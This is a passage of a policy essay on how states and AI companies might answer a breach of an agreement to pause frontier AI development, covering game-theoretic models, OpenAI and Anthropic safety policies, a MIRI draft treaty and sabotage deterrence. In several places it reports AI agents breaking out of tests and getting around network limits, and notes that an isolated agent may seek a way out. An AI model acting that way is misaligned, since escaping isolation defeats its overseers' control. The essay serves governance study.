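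A safer penance would set the breacher back without the responder advancing. The breacher might delete its new model, hand over chips and accept a lower cap, much as Heitzig and colleagues would shift pollution quotas towards an offender without raising the total. The breacher would still keep what it had learned from the forbidden run, so this would probably recover only part of what the responder had lost.

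### Why a breacher might wait

A state that has pulled ahead may have reason to let its rival catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading firm sometimes waits for the follower, even though its profits fall as the follower's capability rises. It waits because a disaster would end both firms' profits, and because it expects both to slow down once they are level.

In one worked example, a leader facing a rival that would race forever gets a payoff of 0.3448 by racing too and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up. The leader loses by slowing down unless the rival will also stop. So a breacher asked to do penance by slowing down needs a believable promise that the responder will stop racing, which the responder may find hard to give when the agreement has just broken down.

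The breacher must also not have got too far ahead of safety research. If the research is far behind the leading system, waiting for it to catch up means living with the danger for a long time and giving up growth, so the leader keeps racing. Penance is more likely to appeal to a breacher that is caught early.

Fudenberg and Koh found that cooperation depends on how the danger of a race compares with two cutoffs. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research moves half as fast as AI can. Below a disaster rate of 0.5, the firms can't sustain a permanent joint slowdown. Between 0.5 and 1, either a joint slowdown or a race can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Above 1, a joint slowdown can last but a race can't.

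The cutoffs differ because racing together and racing alone have different rewards. When both firms speed up, each firm's progress offsets part of the other's gain. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up the whole benefit of its own progress. Between the cutoffs, each firm will therefore race if the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did.

In the middle range of danger, a threat to race forever after any breach is believable and can sustain a pause. But the rule that lets the follower catch up can sustain a permanent pause from the same lower cutoff. The harsher threat therefore doesn't make a pause possible at any additional level of danger, and both firms would want to cancel it after a breach.

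Above the upper cutoff in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm would not race back for long, but it does not need to threaten to, because slowing down is in both firms' interests. In Gan's game, great danger can destroy the agreement. The results differ because of how much risk a second racer adds. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a second racer at the same level adds no risk, so a race that is too dangerous to join is also too dangerous to start. In Gan's game, a lone race is half as dangerous as a mutual one, so a state may be tempted to race alone at a level of danger where its rival would not follow.

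How long firms can hide new models also matters. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay, and below the upper cutoff a long enough delay makes a joint slowdown impossible. With the profit rates above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant risk of disaster, the longest delay that still allows a joint slowdown is about seven times as long at a disaster rate of 0.9 as at 0.6, because a head start is worth less when disaster is likely to cut it short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay.

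### Checking a penance

Inspectors would have to confirm that the breacher had stopped and that the responder went no further than agreed. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about the first task because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips could add to the evidence. But an idle data centre does not prove that the breacher has deleted its new model, since a model is a set of files that somebody may have copied.

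The second task would be awkward for the responder. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections open enough to prove compliance may also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think states could limit this problem by keeping the largest training clusters separate from computers that serve the military. During a penance, however, the breacher would want to know how capable the responder's new model was. Disclosing that would reveal more than confirming that a large training run was under way, and the responder would be disclosing it to a rival that had just cheated it and might want to steal the model.

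Computing power would keep growing in the meantime. A state that broke the agreement, stopped, and cheated again a year later could catch up faster the second time, so inspections would have to become quicker after a breach to give the same protection.

### Threatening a chance of disaster

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear deterrence, explained how a country could make use of the threat of a war that would ruin it and that it would never choose to start. His chapter "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), proposes threatening a step that might lead to disaster, instead of the disaster itself.

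According to History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance*, he illustrated this in another book with two climbers who are roped together beside a crevasse and arguing. Neither can believably threaten to jump, but one can start dancing near the edge, and the other may give in before somebody slips. According to an account of a similar example on History News Network, a threat to drag both people over the edge is not credible, but a threat to take a 60 per cent chance of doing so might be.

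A responder could do something similar by racing briefly. Suppose a full mutual race carried a 60 per cent risk of catastrophe in Gan's game. The responder would get 0.4 from restarting for good and 0.6 from waiting, so a threat to restart for good would not be believable. Now suppose the responder can race for a month and then stop whatever happens, losing an extra 0.1 and running a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe (both figures are invented). The responder gets about 2.27 if the breacher returns to the pause and 0.46 if it doesn't. The month of racing is worthwhile if there is more than about an 8 per cent chance that the breacher will return to the pause.

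So the danger of racing back does not rule out every threat to race. A government could believably threaten to take on a small part of a danger that it would never accept in full. But that part may be hard to measure. Climbers can see the edge and are safe again once they step back from it, whereas nobody knows how much risk a month of frontier development carries, and the resulting model still exists afterwards.

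Threatening to restart AI development works even less well against a breacher that doubts the danger. Roussel and colleagues point out that states act on what they perceive. A state that sees little danger in racing will not be frightened by a rival's threat to race, and will take more risks itself. That gives it the advantage in a contest over who will take more risk, and after a breach the state that sees less danger is likely to be the breacher.

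Katzke and Futerman rely on a different fear. They expect a race to superintelligence to provoke war, because each side would see the other's project as a threat to its survival. Once political leaders understand this, they write, "the specter of such conflict may be enforcement enough". In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (Their table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did, but their text requires the payoffs given here.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival is doing the same. That is why they think inspections can be far from perfect.

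The argument survives some kinds of doubt. A state that broke the agreement and dismissed the idea of losing control of AI might still worry about an attack on its data centres if it believed the responding state was frightened enough to launch one. But attacking a nuclear power could also be ruinous for the attacker, so this threat has the same weakness as the threat to race.

The example is also of little use in deciding what to do after a breach, because a state with those payoffs would breach only if it strongly suspected its rival of cheating. If suspicion was the reason, the responder might do more good by opening its own data centres to inspectors than by retaliating. If the breacher simply wanted to win, its payoffs were different from those in the example.

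In Gan's game, the threat to race is much weaker if the breacher doubts that AI is dangerous. Suppose the breacher thinks AI carries no risk of catastrophe. It then values the pause at 2.8, a lone race at 4.2 and a mutual race at 2.2. The threat of a mutual race still has some force, because the breacher would rather not spend the money or share the prize. But to deter it, the chance of catching it would have to be 70 per cent instead of 32. Even at the start of the pause, when the window is longest, the breacher would be willing to pay for less than a quarter of the monitoring this requires.

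Such a breacher would also refuse the limited penance, because a fifth of strategic control would be worth 1.6 to it and it expects 2.2 from a mutual race. It would demand at least 35 per cent, but the responder, whose own estimate of the danger has not changed, would rather forgive the breach than agree to that. Sanctions could restore the bargain without changing the breacher's beliefs about AI. If they reduced its payoff from racing by more than 0.6, it would again do better to stop and accept a fifth.

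## What company policies and treaty drafts prescribe after a breach

OpenAI's and Anthropic's written policies both let the companies relax their precautions because of what competitors do. The most detailed draft treaty against superintelligence would instead keep every innocent state under its limits and direct the whole response at the state that cheated.

### OpenAI's rule for a less careful competitor

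OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, sets out the safeguards the company's models need. It covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could open new routes. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

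A clause headed "Marginal risk" deals with a competitor that develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then change the safeguards it requires for that type of capability, on these conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed what the competitor did.
- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It announces the change publicly.
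- It keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

The short version of the clause in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) mentions only a competitor that releases such a system. A competitor's unreleased project could also trigger the full clause. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

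The clause is a written rule for matching competitors, though not strictly an answer to a breach, since OpenAI's competitors had not promised it anything. It uses added risk as its measure, as a responding state should.

Meeting the last condition does not guarantee meeting the second. Suppose a competitor's system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and OpenAI's has a 1 per cent chance. If the two risks are independent, the total risk is 10.9 per cent. If OpenAI then relaxed its safeguards until its own system's risk was 8 per cent, it would still be more careful than the competitor, but the total risk would rise to 17.2 per cent.

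The argument behind the clause is strongest for misuse. A criminal who can already get help from an unguarded model gains little if a second model becomes slightly less guarded. The argument is weaker for loss of control, because a misaligned model at OpenAI could cause a disaster even if the competitor's model never did. The clause doesn't distinguish between these dangers and applies equally to AI self-improvement and biological weapons.

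Competitors can also influence OpenAI's decisions without triggering the clause. When the company's internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other developers' models. The framework does not require a public announcement when it does so.

In May 2026 OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of the company's approach. By August OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. No replacement seems to have appeared by early December, so the April 2025 clause is probably still the published rule. The Preparedness Framework also said that OpenAI expected to update it before any model became Critical. If the rewrite was unfinished in September, when OpenAI rated GPT-6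 Astra Critical, the company did not meet that expectation.

### Anthropic's condition for pausing

The 2024 version of Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had a footnote much like OpenAI's clause. It said that Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because the extra risk from Anthropic's models would then be small.

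The version that took effect in February 2026 went further by dropping Anthropic's pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Under this policy, a competitor can release Anthropic from its restraint just by being close behind, even if it has done nothing reckless. If a treaty between states had the same rule, its limits could lapse without any breach, because the weaker side had caught up by lawful means.

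The condition fits Roussel and colleagues' model, in which a state with a large lead has the least to gain by racing. But when the race is close, the condition removes the commitment to pause, and that is when developers in Armstrong and colleagues' model have the strongest reason to cut safety.

### What the companies did in 2026

Both companies nevertheless paused some of their work in 2026, after their models had broken out of tests or shown dangerous abilities.

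On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, which it describes as the ability to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, and that its framework required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

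OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited the evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face break-in as the main reasons for concern. By then the company had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares models for release. It was also holding back its largest planned run of this type.

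OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models after an agent got around its network limits on 20 September. The halt lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. The company also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was still prepared to pause training or hold back models when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

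Anthropic stopped its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It did so about six months after dropping its broader pledge to pause.

OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and it did not demand that its competitors stop too. So a developer might pause training alone when its own systems have just alarmed it, even if its written policy does not require it to.

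This is weak evidence of how a state would respond to a breach. A company that falls behind loses customers and perhaps its independence as a business, but its government still protects it from foreign powers, whereas a state that falls behind a breacher may fear for its sovereignty. In the one-shot models, defeat is therefore much less bad for a company than for a state, which makes holding more attractive to the company.

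The halts were also short. Eleven days would rarely change who leads a race, but a responder might have to keep to its cap for years while the breacher pulled ahead. And the companies had other reasons to stop. Customers do not want software that attacks strangers, and politicians were watching. NPR noted that OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

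The halts are better evidence of how quickly a laboratory can stop and restart. IT之家 reported that OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. The company resumed training after less than two weeks. Restarting that quickly would help a state responding to a breach, since a delay in restarting greatly shortened the time the agreement lasted in Gan's model. But OpenAI still had its staff and chips in place, which a laboratory might not have after several years of a treaty.

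### A draft treaty that leaves no room for matching

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. MIRI is a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

The treaty bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Leading developers passed that size years ago. States must approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. The treaty also bans research into better training methods, because the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year.

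A state that suspects cheating notifies the accused state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation is not good enough, the accuser can ask the treaty's Executive Council for help, including a challenge inspection of the suspected site. The accused state must open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision.

The formal procedure could all happen within about two weeks, whereas the United States took nearly six years to go from raising the INF breach with Russia to suspending the treaty. In Gan's example, the response window is still more than five months long after two years of a pause, so the procedure would use up little of it. Most of the delay would come before the complaint, while the breach was still secret.

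The procedure is weakest against the two states that matter most, the United States and China. They would be the council's only initial members, and the council must approve challenge inspections by consensus, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. The two countries would then have to rely on their own intelligence agencies, although the treaty would also give each of them all the monitoring data collected by the treaty's technical staff.

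*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has similar articles but a different council. Its fifteen member states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, approve inspections by majority vote. A superpower accused of a breach could therefore be outvoted, which might make it less willing to join.

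If the council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, impose further restrictions, require the offender to give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. Giving up hardware would be a form of the safer penance described in the last section.

The council can also recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and bombing data centres. A state may take them on credible evidence that someone is working towards superintelligence in violation of the treaty. The council reviews each action, but the draft does not require its permission beforehand. Scher and colleagues attach a number of conditions:

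- Force must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, states must first try other measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.
- The attacking state must say publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, as soon as security permits.
- It must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended, and it may not use the attack to take territory or change a government.
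- Other parties, including the target if it belongs to the treaty, promise not to treat a measured attack as a provocation or retaliate for it.

Some of these conditions would have little effect in a dispute between the United States and China. Both can veto Security Council resolutions. A state that has broken the treaty's main promise may well break its promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues base the right to attack on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers would deny that a training run is one.

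No provision in the draft lets an innocent state drop its limits in response to a breach. A state can withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it must use those months to remove or permanently disable its large chip clusters and equipment such as chip-making machinery. Even after leaving, it remains a legitimate target if it works towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say they found no withdrawal clause as strict in earlier treaties. They included it because one state's departure might lead others to follow.

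A state that responded to a breach by following the rules would therefore lose its ability to race just as it became legally free to race. A state that left in order to race would presumably refuse to hand over its chips, and the others would then have to resort to sanctions or force.

The draft may also leave a legal gap, because its articles on breach and withdrawal do not mention Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, which might let a responder suspend its obligations after a serious enough breach. A responder that wanted to race could argue that it was suspending the treaty and did not need to withdraw. If negotiators want to forbid matching, they should prohibit it explicitly.

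Scher and colleagues have a good reason to forbid matching a breach, given their belief that superintelligence built with anything like current methods could well kill everyone. On that view, matching does nothing to prevent the catastrophe, and the only useful response is to stop whoever broke the agreement.

They also mention some less violent ways to do that, which they left out of the draft. Each government could hold a switch that permanently disables the other's large chip clusters. Chips could also need regular approval from several countries to keep working, so a breacher's chips would stop if the other countries withheld approval. Either method would act faster than sanctions and carry less risk of war than bombing. But a state planning to break the agreement could use its switch first and leave the responder with nothing to race with. The approval scheme has a similar problem if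 every country needs the others' approval, since the breacher could also withhold approval from the responder.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes sabotage the main deterrent, even without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

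Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with spying and covert interference in training runs, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or power supplies, and bomb the data centres if nothing else worked. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think AI powers are already in roughly this position, because a large AI project is hard to protect.

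Under this doctrine, a state threatens to sabotage a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as under the nuclear doctrine. The state therefore has to act first and may have to act repeatedly.

Sabotage has an advantage over matching the breach because it tries to reduce the danger from the breacher's laboratories, whereas matching leaves that danger in place and adds more at home.

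The figures in Gan's game show how much risk of war this advantage could justify. The responder gets 1.0 if both states race and 2.5 if both return to the pause. Suppose sabotage has an even chance of bringing the breacher back to the pause, and otherwise both states race. With no risk of war, sabotage is then worth 1.75 to the responder. If war would destroy everything the responder values, sabotage is still better than racing in response as long as the chance of war is below about 43 per cent. If sabotage has only a one-in-ten chance of working, the limit is 13 per cent.

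These limits are probably too generous. A breacher that agreed to pause again would keep what it had already learned, so the renewed pause would be worth less than 2.5. Nobody has good estimates of the other numbers.

### Objections to attacking the breacher

The most obvious objection to Protective Actions is the risk of war. In support of these actions, Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet computer worm that destroyed many Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, but a state that attacked American or Chinese data centres would face a country that could destroy its cities.

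Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest several ways to reduce this danger. States could make clear in advance which actions would bring which responses, and they could build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Covert sabotage is also less provocative than bombing, because a training run that fails for unexplained reasons doesn't force a government to respond in public. But secrecy makes the threat a weaker deterrent, because a breacher that blames its own engineers for the failure will try again.

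An attack may also achieve little. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret nuclear programme. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. The 2025 strikes on Iran did serious damage, but within weeks Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, which made it harder to see what was left.

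In the breach imagined in the first section, the forbidden run had already finished. Copies of the model stored elsewhere would survive the bombing of a data centre, but the bombing would make the model harder to use on a large scale and delay the next run. That might be enough if the breacher was still far from anything decisive. The delay would be longer if the breacher could not easily replace its chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states dismantled both the existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country might take a decade or more to build what it needed. Their treaty keeps both so that people do not lose the benefits of existing AI.

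Sabotage also depends on finding the project. Suppose a breacher plans a run of 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the MIRI cap. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, Nvidia's H100 chip is rated at 990 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, about 3,100 chips could finish the run in a month. They would cost roughly $100 million at 2025 prices and draw about 4 megawatts. The largest AI data centres draw hundreds of megawatts, so satellites that can spot them might easily miss a project this small.

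This is why both drafts require states to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and to track new chips from the factory. Both drafts also provide for asylum for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. They concede that a handful of people working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to find. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest inspections that use AI to check for dangerous projects while revealing little else.

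A state that plans to race in response to a breach has to detect it first, as does one that plans sabotage, so poor detection does not favour racing over sabotage. The risk of false alarms does favour racing, up to a point, because a state that prepares to race by mistake can still stand down, while one that bombs a lawful data centre may start a war. A treaty would help prevent false alarms by defining the forbidden act. Without one, a rival has to guess whether an ordinary commercial project has become a bid for dominance.

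### Smaller ways to answer in kind

A responder could withdraw some other form of cooperation or match only part of the breach, instead of bombing the breacher or abandoning its own limits. Neither MIRI draft proposes these steps as retaliation. Most are inferred from earlier arms control or from the models.

**Suspending inspections or data sharing** has a close precedent. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. The United States responded by withholding data and notifications that the treaty required, but both governments said they would keep to its warhead limits. Applying this precedent to AI is an inference.

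The breacher could no longer be sure that the responder was still under the cap, and might also lose useful information about the responder's chips. The responder's own laboratories would not become more dangerous. But the breacher might assume that the responder had secretly started to race, and speed up its own work. It might also expel the responder's inspectors, whom the responder needs even more after a breach.

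The responder should therefore withhold only information that it could do without if the other state withheld the same in return. It might withhold records of chip deliveries, but it should keep sharing warnings about accidents, because each state benefits when the other learns how a model escaped from a test.

**Readying chips without training.** A state responding to a breach could install more chips, assemble a team and prepare the data for a training run without starting it. The United States took a similar step in 2017 by doing missile research that the INF Treaty allowed. Applying the idea to AI is again an inference.

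AI hardware might make this easier because, as Scher and colleagues explain, training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Chips joined by slow cables can serve customers but can't easily train a large model. A responder could lay faster cables in a declared data centre, let inspectors see them, and offer to remove them if the breacher returned to its cap. The chips could keep running existing models in the meantime, so the preparation would cost less than keeping Kennedy's scientists idle.

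The breacher loses only time, because the responder could now catch up sooner. That might matter to a state counting on a long head start, but much less to one expecting to finish within weeks. While the chips are not training anything new, the added risk of an accident is close to zero. The danger is that preparation makes racing easier for a later government, or convinces the breacher that a race has already begun.

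**The responder could raise its cap by the amount of the breach.** If the breacher completed one run four times the permitted size, the responder could complete one run of that size and then return to its original cap. This resembles the catching-up rule in Fudenberg and Koh's model. OpenAI's clause also allows limited matching, but it is stricter because the company must stay more careful than its competitor. The treaty rule described here is inferred from that model and OpenAI's clause.

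The responder would have to measure the breach by capability as well as by the size of the run. If training methods improved threefold in a year and the responder could use them, it would need only about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations to match the capability the breacher had reached a year earlier with 4 × 10²⁴, and a run of the original size would exceed that capability. But if the breacher had developed better methods in secret while the responder obeyed the research ban, the responder might need a bigger run than the breacher's to match it.

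One limited run should add much less risk than an open race. Suppose the breacher's programme has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and the responder's single run has a 2 per cent chance, a figure invented for illustration. The responder's run then adds 1.8 percentage points to the total risk, compared with 9 if its programme were as dangerous as the breacher's. The risk could be lower still if the responder's safeguards were stricter than the breacher's, but the responder would struggle to prove they were, since it can't see into a secret foreign laboratory.

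The breacher loses its lead but suffers no further penalty. A state that wanted higher limits for everyone could therefore cheat, let its rival match it and end up with the treaty it preferred, then do the same again. To prevent this, the responder would need to add a penalty, such as the surrender of chips, and refuse to treat the larger size as the new cap.

**Training in isolation.** Kennedy first responded to the Soviet tests by testing underground, where rock trapped most of the fallout. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to train a matching model on computers cut off from the internet and then keep it switched off. This is also an inference, though some of the methods exist. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and, as a test, has its strongest models try to break out.

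If half the danger comes from using the finished systems, as in Gan's simulation, keeping the model switched off would remove about half of the danger that matching adds. Isolation during training might remove some of the rest. But unlike fallout sealed in rock, an AI agent may look for a way out of its isolation, as OpenAI's agent did in September. OpenAI warns against relying on such barriers alone.

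Knowing that the responder had an equally capable model in reserve might deter the breacher from using its own for coercion. But the reserve model would do little to offset the breacher's economic or scientific advantage, because the responder would get no such benefit from a model it never ran. If the responder began using the model, it would face the rest of the danger.
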